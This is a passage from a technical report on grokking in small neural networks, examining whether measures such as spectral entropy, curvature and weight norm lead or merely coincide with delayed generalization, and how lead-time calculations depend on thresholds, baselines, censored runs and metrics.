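# Leading indicators and coincident signatures of generalization in grokking

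## Delayed generalization and what it means for a measure to lead it

Grokking is generalization to unseen data that comes long after a neural network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*, where they trained small networks to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97, the network got nearly all of its training questions right before step 1,000 but needed close to a million steps to do as well on questions it had not seen. For the first hundred thousand steps it showed almost no sign of generalization, so it would have seemed only to have memorized its training data.

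Researchers have since computed many quantities from such networks during the long plateau in test accuracy. Most are complexity measures, which are calculated from a network's weights, activations or loss surface and are meant to measure how simple or structured its solution is. Many change around the time test accuracy rises, and several papers each present one as an early sign of the rise. That claim can mean different things, some much easier to support than others.

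### One standard run

Addition modulo 97 works like a clock with 97 hours, so 60 plus 50 gives 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 questions and 97 possible answers, so guessing succeeds about 1% of the time. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in its input indicates that 12 comes just before 13. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses a fifth of the questions for training and the rest for testing. With larger training shares, the networks generalize without the delay characteristic of grokking.

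Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the architecture behind today's language models, on 1,881 questions from this task. At each training step, the optimizer takes a batch of 512 questions and adjusts the weights slightly in a direction that would reduce the error on them. The team ran the training from ten random starting points, or seeds. Training accuracy reached 100% by about step 500, while test accuracy stayed near chance for thousands of steps and passed 99% at step 14,360 on average. In a five-seed repeat with the same settings, the runs generalized between steps 9,200 and 26,500.

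The memorization step, T_mem, is the first training step at which training accuracy passes a stated threshold. The grokking step, T_grok, is the first at which test accuracy passes a stated threshold, under a stated rule for how long it must stay above it. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) sets both thresholds at 99%. Other papers use different thresholds, which shifts T_mem and T_grok. In the ten-seed experiment, the delay T_grok − T_mem was nearly 14,000 steps.

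The optimizer in these runs is AdamW, which updates the weights by the rule

θ(t+1) = (1 − ηλ) θ(t) − η u(t)

Here θ(t) is all the weights at step t, and u(t) is the direction that AdamW derives from the training error. The learning rate η sets the step size. Weight decay is the factor in brackets, which shrinks all weights by a small fraction at every step, and λ sets its strength. In the standard run, η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so the fraction is one thousandth. A weight that received no updates from the training error would lose half its size in about 693 steps, so weights stay large only where those updates keep offsetting the decay.

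*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes late generalization to competition between two circuits, internal mechanisms that turn a question into an answer. The network quickly learns a memorizing circuit, which stores the training answers. It takes longer to learn a generalizing circuit, which produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Once both fit the training data, weight decay penalizes the memorizing circuit more, so training shifts strength to the generalizing one and test accuracy rises. This explanation led to a new prediction, confirmed by experiment, that a network that has already grokked will return to memorizing if it trains further on a dataset small enough that memorizing requires smaller weights than generalizing.

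It is less clear how far grokking depends on weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run, to show how late generalization can begin. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), networks trained on addition modulo 97 with λ at 1 or 2 generalized within 6,000 steps, while those without decay overfitted for a long time and then generalized slowly. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports no grokking without regularization (weight decay or a similar penalty). Weight decay most likely controls how quickly networks generalize, so a short run without it would be hard to tell from one that would never generalize.

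Nanda and colleagues also reverse-engineered a trained network, one that added numbers modulo 113. They found that it turns each number into an angle, at a handful of frequencies, and adds by rotating around a circle. When they traced this mechanism back through training, they saw that it formed gradually while test accuracy was still poor. Test accuracy rose suddenly afterwards, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorizing solution. The network was therefore changing while test accuracy stayed flat, so it is reasonable to look for an early sign of generalization.

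### What researchers measure

The simplest candidate is the weight norm, the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares); the first-passage paper models the grokking delay as the time the squared norm takes to shrink to a threshold. Rank and spectral entropy express how many independent directions a weight matrix, or a layer's activations, really use. For spectral entropy, let p_k be the share of the activations' variance that lies along the k-th of d directions. The normalized entropy is then

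H = −(Σ p_k log p_k) / log d

which equals 1 when the variance spreads evenly and 0 when a single direction carries all of it. In the ten standard runs it fell from about 0.78 at the start to about 0.61 at the grokking step.

Curvature and flatness describe how steeply training error rises as the weights move away from their current values. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) tracks a curvature signal, and *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) tracks a form of flatness near the network's output. Measuring agreement with a known circuit requires someone to have worked out the solution first. Nanda and colleagues, for example, delete every frequency except those the finished circuit uses and record how much error remains. Compressed description length is the size of the smallest file that can store a network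 with about the same performance. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) found that it rises while the network memorizes and falls as it generalizes, and that it stays high in unregularized networks, which never generalized in those experiments.

### Leading, coincident and lagging

Economists classify statistics by when they turn relative to a recession, and this report uses the same terms. A leading indicator changes before generalization and improves forecasts of whether or when it will happen. A coincident signature changes at the same time as generalization and gives no usable warning. A lagging measure reaches its new level only after generalization.

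The lead time of a measure is the grokking step minus the step at which the measure counts as having changed. In one run of *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), on subtraction modulo 97, the curvature signal began to rise sharply at step 2,000 and the network generalized at step 3,600, a lead of 1,600 steps. Compression of the embedding, the table that turns each number into a vector, can instead finish after generalization. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026), the embedding's effective rank kept falling and settled at least 10,000 steps after test accuracy had risen.

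A positive lead time meets only half of the definition of a leading indicator. The curvature signal also grew to 30 to 50 times its baseline in control tasks where the networks never generalized, so growth alone is not enough to predict generalization.

### Coming first, forecasting and causing

Papers on grokking often fail to separate three claims about a measure, namely that it changes first, that it improves a forecast, and that it helps cause generalization. Nanda and colleagues combine the first and third by defining hidden progress measures as ones that precede the transition and have a causal link to it. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), uses a weaker definition, in which a progress measure varies continuously as a mechanism forms and so can track it before behaviour changes. A few invented cases show how some of these claims can be true of a measure when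 others are false.

Suppose a measure drops at step 400 in each of ten runs with identical settings, and the runs generalize at steps scattered between 9,000 and 26,000. The measure leads generalization by thousands of steps in every run, but it can't be used to predict which run will generalize early. Memorization itself behaves this way. In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) trained 180 networks on nine tasks. Memorization came before grokking in all 179 networks that grokked, and within each task every network memorized at the same checkpoint. The paper's own measure, the number of hidden units that agree on one component of the task's structure, was little better at predicting when a network would grok. The step at which the units came into agreement correlated only weakly with the grokking step (a rank correlation of 0.18, where 1 is a perfect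 match), and Sivasankar withdrew an earlier version's claims that the measure predicts and causes grokking.

Suppose a programmer adds to the network a block of weights that connects to nothing. The training error doesn't affect the block, so only weight decay changes it, and its norm halves after about 1,386 steps when λ is 0.5, 693 when λ is 1 and 346 when λ is 2. Suppose also that the three runs generalize at steps 20,000, 10,000 and 5,000. The halving comes first in each run, and multiplying its step by 14.4 gives the grokking step almost exactly. Yet deleting the block would not change when the network generalizes. Weight decay is a shared driver, a factor that affects both the measure and the grokking step and so makes them correlate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* gives the classic example of a fall in air pressure, which lowers the mercury in a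 barometer and shortly afterwards brings a storm. The barometer forecasts the storm, but pushing the mercury back up would not prevent it. Among runs with the same λ, the block's norm always halves at the same step, so it can't predict which of them will generalize earlier.

The Granger test, a common statistical tool that dates from 1969, can hide the difference between predicting an outcome and causing it. It checks whether past values of one series improve the forecast of another. People speak of "Granger causality", but the test concerns only forecasting. Barometer readings should pass it easily as a predictor of storms, although they don't cause them.

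A measure can forecast when a network will generalize without changing beforehand. For example, the rank of the embedding might stay level throughout the flat stretch, at 40 in some runs and 60 in others, and fall in all of them only after generalization. The fall comes too late to be a warning, but if the runs at 40 always generalize before the runs at 60, the rank at step 1,000 already predicts their order. Settings fixed before training can also predict when a network will generalize. On a task of combining permutations, Power and colleagues found that when around 25 to 30% of the data was used for training, each one-point reduction in that share raised the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. Someone who knows the training share can therefore make a forecast without looking inside the network.

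In the remaining case, a cause gives no advance warning. Suppose a network has a finished addition circuit behind a single weight that acts as a gate, and test accuracy rises as the gate opens over 50 steps. Holding the gate shut would prevent generalization, so the gate is a cause. If the log has one entry every 100 steps, both changes could easily appear in the same entry, and a finer log would give at most 50 steps of warning in a run of 14,000. Han and colleagues describe something close to this for flatness, which in their grokking runs appeared with generalization and never before it, although training against flatness delayed generalization.

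Each of these claims can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence. The spectral-entropy paper makes all three about one measure. As evidence that the measure comes first, entropy dropped before generalization in all ten runs, by 1,020 steps on average. As evidence that it can forecast, a formula based on the distance between the current entropy and a threshold accounted for about half of the variance in the time remaining before generalization. To test causation, Truong and colleagues kept the entropy from collapsing by blending each example's activations with a tenth of another's, and grokking came 5,020 steps later on average. That difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), but a larger experiment that also controlled the weight norm found a longer and much clearer delay. The team also saw entropy collapse in multilayer perceptrons, a simpler kind of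 network, that never generalized, so a fall in entropy alone is not enough to show that a network will generalize.

The distinction between leading and coincident measures matters most to someone deciding during training whether to continue. At step 5,000 of a standard run, training accuracy is perfect and test accuracy is near chance. A coincident signature can't help with the decision at that point, though it may explain a great deal afterwards. For example, DeMoss and colleagues tie compressed size to a mathematical bound on test error, and that link would hold even if the size fell at the same step as accuracy rose. Measures of agreement with a known circuit don't help someone training a model on a task for the first time either, because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then compute them on earlier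 checkpoints.

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that grokking is largely confined to small algorithmic datasets and is no practical concern in training frontier models, and that its value lies in testing broader theories of how networks learn. Grokking is convenient for testing claims about early warning because one run of the standard task, modular addition, takes about five minutes on a single graphics card. Researchers can therefore repeat it hundreds of times and count how often a supposed warning was right.

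## How the lead time of a measure is calculated

A lead time is the gap between two dates in a training run:

lead time = T_grok − T_onset

The lead time of a measure is T_grok − T_onset, where T_grok is the step at which the run groks and T_onset is the step from which the measure counts as changed under an onset rule. Some papers divide the lead time by T_grok to get a lead fraction, so a lead of 3,000 steps in a run that groks at step 4,000 is 75%.

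T_grok and T_onset both depend on choices the researcher makes. Test accuracy climbs over hundreds or thousands of steps and can fall back, so T_grok depends on how high accuracy must go and how long it must stay there. The measure also drifts and fluctuates, so T_onset depends on the baseline the researcher compares it with, how large a change counts, and the stretch of training over which the change must happen. Both dates also depend on how often the training program logs data.

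### A curvature signal and its onset rule

The curvature signal that Xu tracks is the commutator defect, which expresses how far two training steps differ when their order is swapped. Take two batches of training examples, A and B. Starting from weights θ, make one plain gradient step on A and then one on B. Then return to θ and make the same steps in the other order:

θ_AB = θ − η g_A(θ) − η g_B(θ − η g_A(θ))

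θ_BA = θ − η g_B(θ) − η g_A(θ − η g_B(θ))

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η g_A(θ)‖ · ‖η g_B(θ)‖)

Here g_A(θ) is the gradient of the training error on batch A, the direction in which that error rises fastest, and the double bars stand for length. Suppose a network has a single weight, equal to 1, and the step size η is 0.1. Suppose also that A's gradient always equals the weight and B's gradient is always 1. Using A first takes the weight from 1 to 0.9 to 0.8, while using B first takes it from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81. The end points differ by 0.01, and dividing by the product of the two step lengths, 0.1 × 0.1, gives a defect of 1. If A's gradient were also always 1, both orders would end at 0.8 and the defect would be 0. The defect is large where the gradient changes quickly as the weights change, so it serves as a proxy for curvature that takes little compute.

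Xu measures the defect on five pairs of batches every 100 to 500 training steps and takes the median. The onset is the first step at which this median exceeds both an absolute floor of 20 and ten times the baseline, which is the median of the first three readings. The floor is the higher threshold whenever the baseline is below 2. It guards against false onsets when early readings are close to zero, where a tenfold rise might be noise.

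The rule comes from Xu's earlier paper on modular arithmetic, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*. Xu later applied it unchanged to two other tasks. In Dyck, a network trained on only 50 strings reads a string of 24 parentheses and gives the nesting depth at each position. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions.

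### Dating the grokking step

On both of these tasks, Xu counts a run as grokked when test accuracy reaches 98% at three evaluations in a row. In one Dyck run, with seed 42 and a learning rate of 0.01, the lead comes entirely from requiring three evaluations instead of one. The defect's onset came at step 900, when test accuracy also first reached 98%. Accuracy then fell back and did not meet the three-evaluation requirement until step 11,900. The lead is therefore 11,000 steps under Xu's rule, but it would be 0 if the first crossing counted. In each of the three runs at this learning rate, test accuracy crossed 98% between 80 and 87 times.

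Xu argues for the sustained rule, which makes sense for anyone who needs a network that keeps working. But someone who saves copies of the weights during training could have kept the one from step 900. A 98% score is unlikely to be luck on a test set of 5,000 strings, so for that person the defect gave no warning.

Even in runs that oscillate less, the lead time depends on how grokking is dated. Later in the same paper, Xu dates grokking by the first checkpoint at 95% for some of the same seeds and learning rates. The onsets don't change, but the leads shrink by more than half.

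| Task and seed | Onset | T_grok, first at 95% | Lead | T_grok, 98% three times running | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 42 | 200 | 600 | 400 | 2,900 | 2,700 |
| Dyck, 137 | 200 | 1,400 | 1,200 | 4,400 | 4,200 |
| Dyck, 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | 800 | 7,500 | 7,300 |
| SCAN, 42 | 700 | 3,000 | 2,300 | 6,500 | 5,800 |
| SCAN, 137 | 1,700 | 4,000 | 2,300 | 7,000 | 5,300 |
| SCAN, 2024 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 7,200 | 6,200 |

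On Dyck, the average lead is 800 steps by the first rule and 4,733 by the second. The order of the runs also changes, with seed 2024 grokking second by the first rule and last by the second. All three Dyck onsets fall at step 200, so the differences in lead between these runs come entirely from T_grok. Readings are 100 steps apart, so step 200 is also among the first three readings, which set the baseline, and the onset could hardly have come sooner.

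Leads from different papers are even harder to compare. In the modular-arithmetic paper, accuracy must hold at 98% for a run to count as grokked, but the lead is measured to the first step at which accuracy reaches 90%. Xu nevertheless compares the three tasks directly, fitting a power law between lead and T_grok for each.

### Baselines and multiples

*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) measures the distance between a network's internal representations of questions with different answers, relative to the scatter among those with the same answer. The signal occurs when this ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, and T_grok is the first evaluation above 95% accuracy. In all eight seeds of multiplication modulo 97, the signal came before T_grok, by 950 steps on average.

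A baseline taken at step 3,000 limits how long the lead can be, because no flag can be raised before then. In single runs on different operations, Golwala found leads of 400 steps for multiplication and 2,900 for division, and concluded that the lead grows with the algebraic complexity of the task. But the multiplication run grokked at step 3,900 and the division run at step 9,100, so the largest possible leads were 900 and 6,100 steps. The observed leads were 44% and 48% of those maximums. Most of the apparent difference comes from the division run grokking later.

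Another of Golwala's signals, a slow-moving average of the gradient, shows the same weakness more clearly. It triggers when the average falls below half its value at step 3,000. In three of the eight runs, it triggered at the next reading, step 3,100, so their leads of 1,900 to 2,300 steps reflect little more than the distance from the baseline to the grokking step. In the other five, it triggered 300 to 6,500 steps after grokking.

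The threshold for what counts as a change has a more predictable effect, since a lower threshold gives an earlier date. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, the signal is the error of a simple linear model fitted to the recent course of the network's confidence in the correct answers. An alarm at five times the run's baseline had a median lead of 1,774 steps. Requiring ten times the baseline in two successive windows reduced the median lead to 1,068 steps, but also reduced the number of false alarms.

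Those medians cover only the alarms that came before grokking, so they could not have been negative. In a smaller comparison in the same paper, the alarm fired in all four runs that grokked, but it fired before the grokking step in only two. The median lead of about 601 steps covers only those two runs, so it doesn't show that the alarm came too late in the other two.

### The spectral-entropy threshold

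Truong and colleagues measure spectral entropy in the layer just before the output. Every 200 steps, they pass the same 512 training questions through the network and record the layer's 128 activations for each question. They divide each eigenvalue of the activations' covariance matrix by the sum of the eigenvalues to get the variance shares p_k, and use these to compute the normalized entropy H. H is easier to interpret when converted to d^H, the number of equally used directions that would have the same entropy. With d = 128, the starting H of about 0.78 corresponds to 44 directions, and an H of 0.609 corresponds to 19.

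The paper's central finding is that entropy fell below a critical threshold of 0.609 before test accuracy reached 99% in all ten runs. But that threshold is the average of the ten runs' entropies at the grokking step itself, and the individual values range from 0.584 to 0.654. Truong and colleagues report that entropy falls steadily, so a run that was at 0.654 when it grokked had not yet fallen to 0.609. It may never have done so, because entropy fell by only another 0.039 on average between grokking and the end of training, which would leave such a run at 0.615.

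The five-seed repeat of the experiment tests the threshold on new runs, with results reported for each seed. Two of the five runs had reached the entropy threshold of 0.609 by the time they grokked. The other three grokked before reaching it, at entropies of 0.617, 0.621 and 0.654. Either entropy is less steady than the paper describes, or the claim that every run crosses the threshold before grokking is wrong.

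The average lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different onset rule, although the summary of the findings attributes it to the threshold. Under this rule, the onset is the first evaluation at which entropy has dropped by more than 0.05 within a rolling window of five evaluations, or 1,000 steps. Over a whole run, entropy falls from 0.78 to 0.609 in about 14,360 steps, or about 0.012 per thousand steps, so the rule requires a fall roughly four times faster than average. The onset came before grokking in all ten runs, which is decent evidence that entropy falls faster shortly before the network generalizes. This is a narrower claim than saying that every network must pass a fixed entropy level.

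On a task of combining permutations, the rolling-window rule fired before grokking in only five of ten runs, so the other five had no lead under the stated rule. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the window, which is coarse for runs that grok within 5,400 steps, and they may well be right.

### Thresholds that exist only in hindsight

A threshold averaged over finished runs can be useful if the researcher then fixes it and applies it to new runs. Golwala did something similar, choosing all the thresholds on one separate seed before the main experiments. Some onset rules can't be applied during a run because they need information from later in that run. For example, Truong and colleagues report an average advance warning of 12,370 steps, counted from the first step at which their entropy-based forecast came within 20% of the true grokking step. That first step can be identified only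 after the run has grokked.

Truong's date for the compression of the embedding also depends on the end of the run, deliberately, since it belongs to an audit of finished runs. The rule takes the effective rank at the grokking step and the floor that the rank reaches in the last tenth of training. Compression counts as complete at the first step after grokking when the rank has fallen 90% of the way to the floor. If the rank is 50 at grokking and the floor is 7, compression is complete when the rank reaches 11.3. In some runs, the rank held level at about 22 after grokking and much later collapsed to about 4, so a shorter run would have had a different floor and date. Truong checks that the floor has levelled off before using it.

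Because the search starts at T_grok, this rule can never give a positive lead, and it covers only the part of the fall that remains after grokking. In a transformer without layer normalization (a step that rescales activations inside the network), 87% of the total fall in rank was over by the grokking step. In a longer sweep of that kind of model, the rule still put compression about 27,000 steps after grokking. Dating compression to the step where the rank had completed half of its total fall would have put it before grokking, so two reasonable definitions give lead times of opposite sign for the same curve.

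### Comparing the start of one curve with the end of another

Most published lead times start at an early point in the measure's change and end at a late point in the rise of test accuracy. This choice alone can produce a positive lead, even for a coincident signature. Suppose a measure is an exact copy of test accuracy, which takes 2,000 steps to rise from 10% to 90%. If the measure counts as changed at 10% and the network counts as grokked at 90%, the measure has a lead time of 2,000 steps, although it changes at the same time as test accuracy.

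Fitting a curve is one way round this. Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, fit the same S-shaped function to training and test accuracy:

A(t) = a · erf(s (t − t*)) + b

The error function, erf, rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and a and b stretch and shift it to cover the range from chance to final accuracy. The fitted t* is the midpoint of the jump, and s measures its sharpness. The method uses every reading, so one noisy evaluation has little effect on the result, and a poor fit suggests that the jump doesn't have the assumed shape. The Dyck run that kept crossing 98% would presumably fit badly, which would be a reason to be cautious about assigning it a single grokking step.

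The lead also depends on the choice of accuracy threshold. On the fitted curve, when accuracy rises from near 0 to 100%, it takes about 0.41 times as long to go from 90% to 99% as from 10% to 90%. In the example above, raising the grokking threshold from 90% to 99% would add about 815 steps to the lead of every measure. Miller and colleagues found that jumps were less sharp in runs with a longer delay relative to memorization, both in a linear model and in a small network that computes the parity of a string of bits. If this also holds for transformers, the choice of threshold affects the lead most in runs with a long delay, where leads look longest.

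Applying the same function to a complexity measure would allow a comparison of midpoints, and the copy of test accuracy would then have a lead of exactly zero. But a midpoint doesn't show when a change begins, which is what a warning depends on. A measure that rises without an S shape would still need another method.

### Runs with a date missing

Some runs grok even though the measure never meets its onset rule. On SCAN, 12 of Xu's 13 runs grokked, and the defect met its onset rule in 11 of those. Xu reports that the defect came first in 11 of 11 runs, which excludes the run that grokked without an onset. If that run is included, the defect preceded grokking in 11 of 12.

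The gap is wider in the modular-arithmetic paper. Four operations grokked at all six learning rates, which with three seeds each makes 72 runs, but only 43 enter the fit of lead against T_grok. Most of the missing 29 are probably fast runs. At high learning rates the defect peaked at only 20 to 60, barely above the floor of 20, and at the highest rate the networks grokked after about 200 steps. A fit on logarithms also can't include a lead of zero or less. Training stopped soon after a network grokked, so a defect that rose later would look the same as one that never rose.

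In other runs the measure changes but the network has not grokked when training ends. Such a run is censored, which means its grokking step is known only to be later than the end of training. The same problem arises in medical studies when patients are still alive at the study's close. *Budget-constrained Active Learning to Effectively De-censor Survival Data* (2025) treats a censored time as a lower bound on the true one. If a measure changed at step 4,000 and training stopped at step 15,000, the lead time is at least 11,000 steps, provided the network would eventually have grokked.

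Leaving out censored runs, which had not grokked when training stopped, biases the averages. In the experiment that kept entropy high while matching the weight norm, 28 of 30 runs grokked within 50,000 steps, at step 22,664 on average. If that average covers only the 28, counting the other two at step 50,000 raises it to 24,486 and increases the delay caused by the intervention from about 8,300 steps to more than 10,100. These new figures are lower bounds, because the two runs would have grokked after step 50,000, if at all.

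The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026) sets out for patient data, makes use of censored runs without inventing dates for them. It estimates the share of runs that have not yet grokked by step t:

S(t) = Π (1 − d_j / n_j), over all grokking steps t_j up to t

Here d_j is the number of runs that grok at step t_j, and n_j is the number still training and ungrokked just before it. Suppose three runs grok at steps 9,000, 12,000 and 20,000, a fourth stops ungrokked at 15,000 and a fifth stops ungrokked at 50,000. The estimate falls to 4/5 at step 9,000 and to 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.6 at step 12,000. After the fourth run stops, two runs remain, so the estimate falls to 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 at step 20,000. The estimated median is step 20,000, where the estimate first falls below one half, whereas the median of the three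 observed grokking steps is 12,000. The method assumes that the decision to stop a run is independent of when it would have grokked. A fixed limit of 50,000 steps meets that condition, but stopping runs early because they seem unlikely to grok does not.

### Gaps between checkpoints

An event appears in a log at the first reading after it happens, so its recorded step can be late by up to one interval. If test accuracy is logged every a steps and the measure every m steps, a recorded lead of L means the true lead is between L − a and L + m. The entropy runs have readings every 200 steps, so a recorded lead of 1,020 steps in one run could be a true lead of anywhere from 820 to 1,220. One of Xu's Dyck runs has a lead of 200 steps, from an onset at step 1,000 to grokking at step 1,200. With readings 200 steps apart or more, the two events could have happened at almost the same time.

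Averaging over many runs removes this error only if accuracy and the measure are logged at the same interval. If accuracy is logged every 100 steps and the measure every 500, the recorded onset is 250 steps late on average and the recorded grokking step is 50 steps late, so the average lead is 200 steps too short.

Widely spaced checkpoints can also hide the shape of a change. Xu tracked another quantity, the gap in strength between the second and third main directions of recent weight updates, through six runs that grokked. The gap fell steadily in the four runs with ordinary checkpoint spacing. In the two runs that Xu retrained with denser checkpoints, it fluctuated as it fell, and a rule that dates onset by a first crossing could give a different date for each of those fluctuations.

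### Reporting a lead

Researchers can settle most of these choices before the first run. For T_grok, they need to choose an accuracy threshold, the number of evaluations for which it must hold, and whether T_grok is the first or last of those evaluations. For the onset, they need a baseline, a size of change and a window, and any tuning of these should use separate runs. The plan should also state how often accuracy and the measure are logged, how long the runs last, and how to count runs that lack an onset or a T_grok. The main result is the lead time calculated with these definitions.

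The next step is to recalculate the lead time from the saved logs, changing one definition at a time, and report each result. This needs no new training. Sensible variations would be accuracy thresholds of 90%, 95% and 99%, each with and without a holding rule, and half and double the chosen multiple of the baseline. The report should also give results for individual runs, including those with no lead, because an average over successful warnings leaves out the failures.

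Truong's audit of embedding rank comes closest to this practice. It varies five settings, one at a time, on two tasks. Raising the accuracy threshold from 90% to 99% increased the median lag on addition only from 18,000 to 20,000 steps. The tolerance around the final floor had a much larger effect, with the lag across both tasks ranging from 10,500 steps under a loose tolerance to 25,500 under a strict one. Truong's claim that the lag is at least 10,000 steps holds under all of these settings.

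## How the choice of metric, basis and time axis changes the order of events

A lead time also depends on the metric a researcher uses for generalization and the basis they use to analyze the network's activations. Changing either can turn a lead into a lag. Changing the unit of time can't reverse the order of events within one run, but it can change which of two runs has the longer lead.

### Accuracy and what it leaves out

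On modular addition, the network assigns a probability to every possible answer. Accuracy counts a question as right only when the correct answer has the highest probability. Suppose the probability of the correct answer to one question rises from 1% to 45% while that of one wrong answer stays at 50%. Accuracy on that question is zero throughout, but the loss, minus the natural logarithm of the correct answer's probability, falls from 4.6 to 0.8. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general rule that the share of cases in which a continuous score exceeds a threshold can jump even if the score changes smoothly.

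The effect is larger when several outputs must all be right. On SCAN, Xu counts a command as correct only if the network produces the whole sequence of actions, which can be 13 tokens long. If the network gets each token right with probability a and errors are independent, it gets a 13-token sequence right with probability a¹³. Per-token accuracies of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 give sequence accuracies of 0.25, 0.51 and 0.88. To reach the 98% that Xu requires for grokking, the network would need a per-token accuracy of 99.84%.

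Per-token accuracy leads sequence accuracy by construction. If token errors were independent and the per-token error halved every 1,000 steps, per-token accuracy would pass 90% about 3,600 steps before sequence accuracy did, even though both are measured on the same outputs. Real errors are not independent, since a network that misreads "twice" will probably get several tokens wrong at once. This clustering narrows the gap, but it can't reverse the order when all outputs have the same length, because the share of fully correct sequences can then never exceed the share of correct tokens.

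Xu's other task, Dyck, has an easier target. A run must get 98% of the individual nesting depths right, and with independent errors a network at that level would get only about 62% of the 24-symbol strings entirely right. The same 98% threshold therefore marks a later stage of learning on SCAN, which lengthens the leads there. Within SCAN, a network with 95% per-token accuracy would get about 90% of two-token outputs right and 51% of 13-token outputs, so short commands would seem to generalize first.

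### Progress that test loss also hides

Switching from accuracy to loss does not always reveal earlier progress. In the main run that Nanda and colleagues analysed, on addition modulo 113, test loss also stayed high until about epoch 9,400. They found earlier progress by splitting the network's raw scores for the possible answers, taken across all 113 × 113 questions, into a sum of waves. Restricted loss is the loss computed from only the waves at the finished circuit's five frequencies. Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions after deleting those waves. The deletion removes the generalizing circuit's contribution but barely affects the memorizing solution, which spreads over many frequencies.

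Excluded loss fell until epoch 1,400, while the network memorized. It then rose because the network's training answers increasingly depended on the circuit that the excluded-loss calculation deletes. Restricted loss began to fall between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while ordinary training and test loss stayed flat. Test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. Generalization therefore starts much earlier when dated by restricted loss than when dated by test loss.

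Both curves depend on frequencies known only from the finished network, and Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the transition will happen. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends both losses to tasks that combine elements of a mathematical group, such as permutations, and again finds that grokking comes only after restricted loss has started to fall. Reverse engineering is unnecessary when the task has a known answer pattern. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), the correct rule is a checkerboard on a 48 × 48 grid of inputs, so the researchers know before training starts which part of the output to keep.

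### Jumps that come from the metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made the multiplication argument about language models, whose abilities sometimes seem to appear suddenly as the models get larger. They tested the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. With answers of four or five digits, accuracy seemed to jump at a certain model size. Token edit distance, roughly the number of wrong tokens, improved smoothly on the same outputs. A larger test set also showed that the small models scored above chance, which 100 questions can't detect if accuracy is half a percent. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics.

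Later work found jumps that a smoother metric does not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks models' performance on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, over the course of training. It measures performance by accuracy, by the probability of the correct choice, and by the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Under all three metrics, performance started to improve only once the loss on the training text fell below a certain level. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps, while others persist, for example as a split between seeds that do well and seeds that do badly.

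Grokking has both kinds of case. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) studies a linear model that counts a prediction as right if its squared error is below a tolerance ε. With large samples, accuracy depends only on the loss L:

accuracy = erf(√(ε / 2L))

A loss of 100ε gives an accuracy of 8%, a loss of ε gives 68%, and a loss of ε/4 gives 95%. Suppose training and test loss both halve every 1,000 steps, and test loss is always 32 times larger. Because 32 is five doublings, test accuracy follows the same curve as training accuracy exactly 5,000 steps later. A plot of accuracy would show delayed generalization, although both losses kept halving at the same rate throughout. Miller and colleagues suggest that a threshold like this may produce the S-shaped jumps they fitted.

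*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) reports a similar case in a network trained to imitate another network. The trained network's accuracy curves showed grokking, but its test loss followed its training loss throughout, so the paper argues that researchers should study loss. But the accuracy metric can't explain the delay in modular addition, where test loss stays high for thousands of steps after training loss has fallen.

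### Learning the signal without reaching the target

Even a perfect measurement of what the network has learned need not move in step with test accuracy. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, show this in a model simple enough to solve. Each input has a label y, which is 1 or −1, one weak core feature that always gives the label's sign, and d nuisance features of pure noise. The model's output is θy plus a contribution from the nuisance features, whose weights form a vector w. Training raises θ, the core coefficient, from near 0 towards 1. On new inputs,

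test accuracy = Φ(θ / ‖w‖)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Test accuracy thus depends on how large the core coefficient is compared with the nuisance weights.

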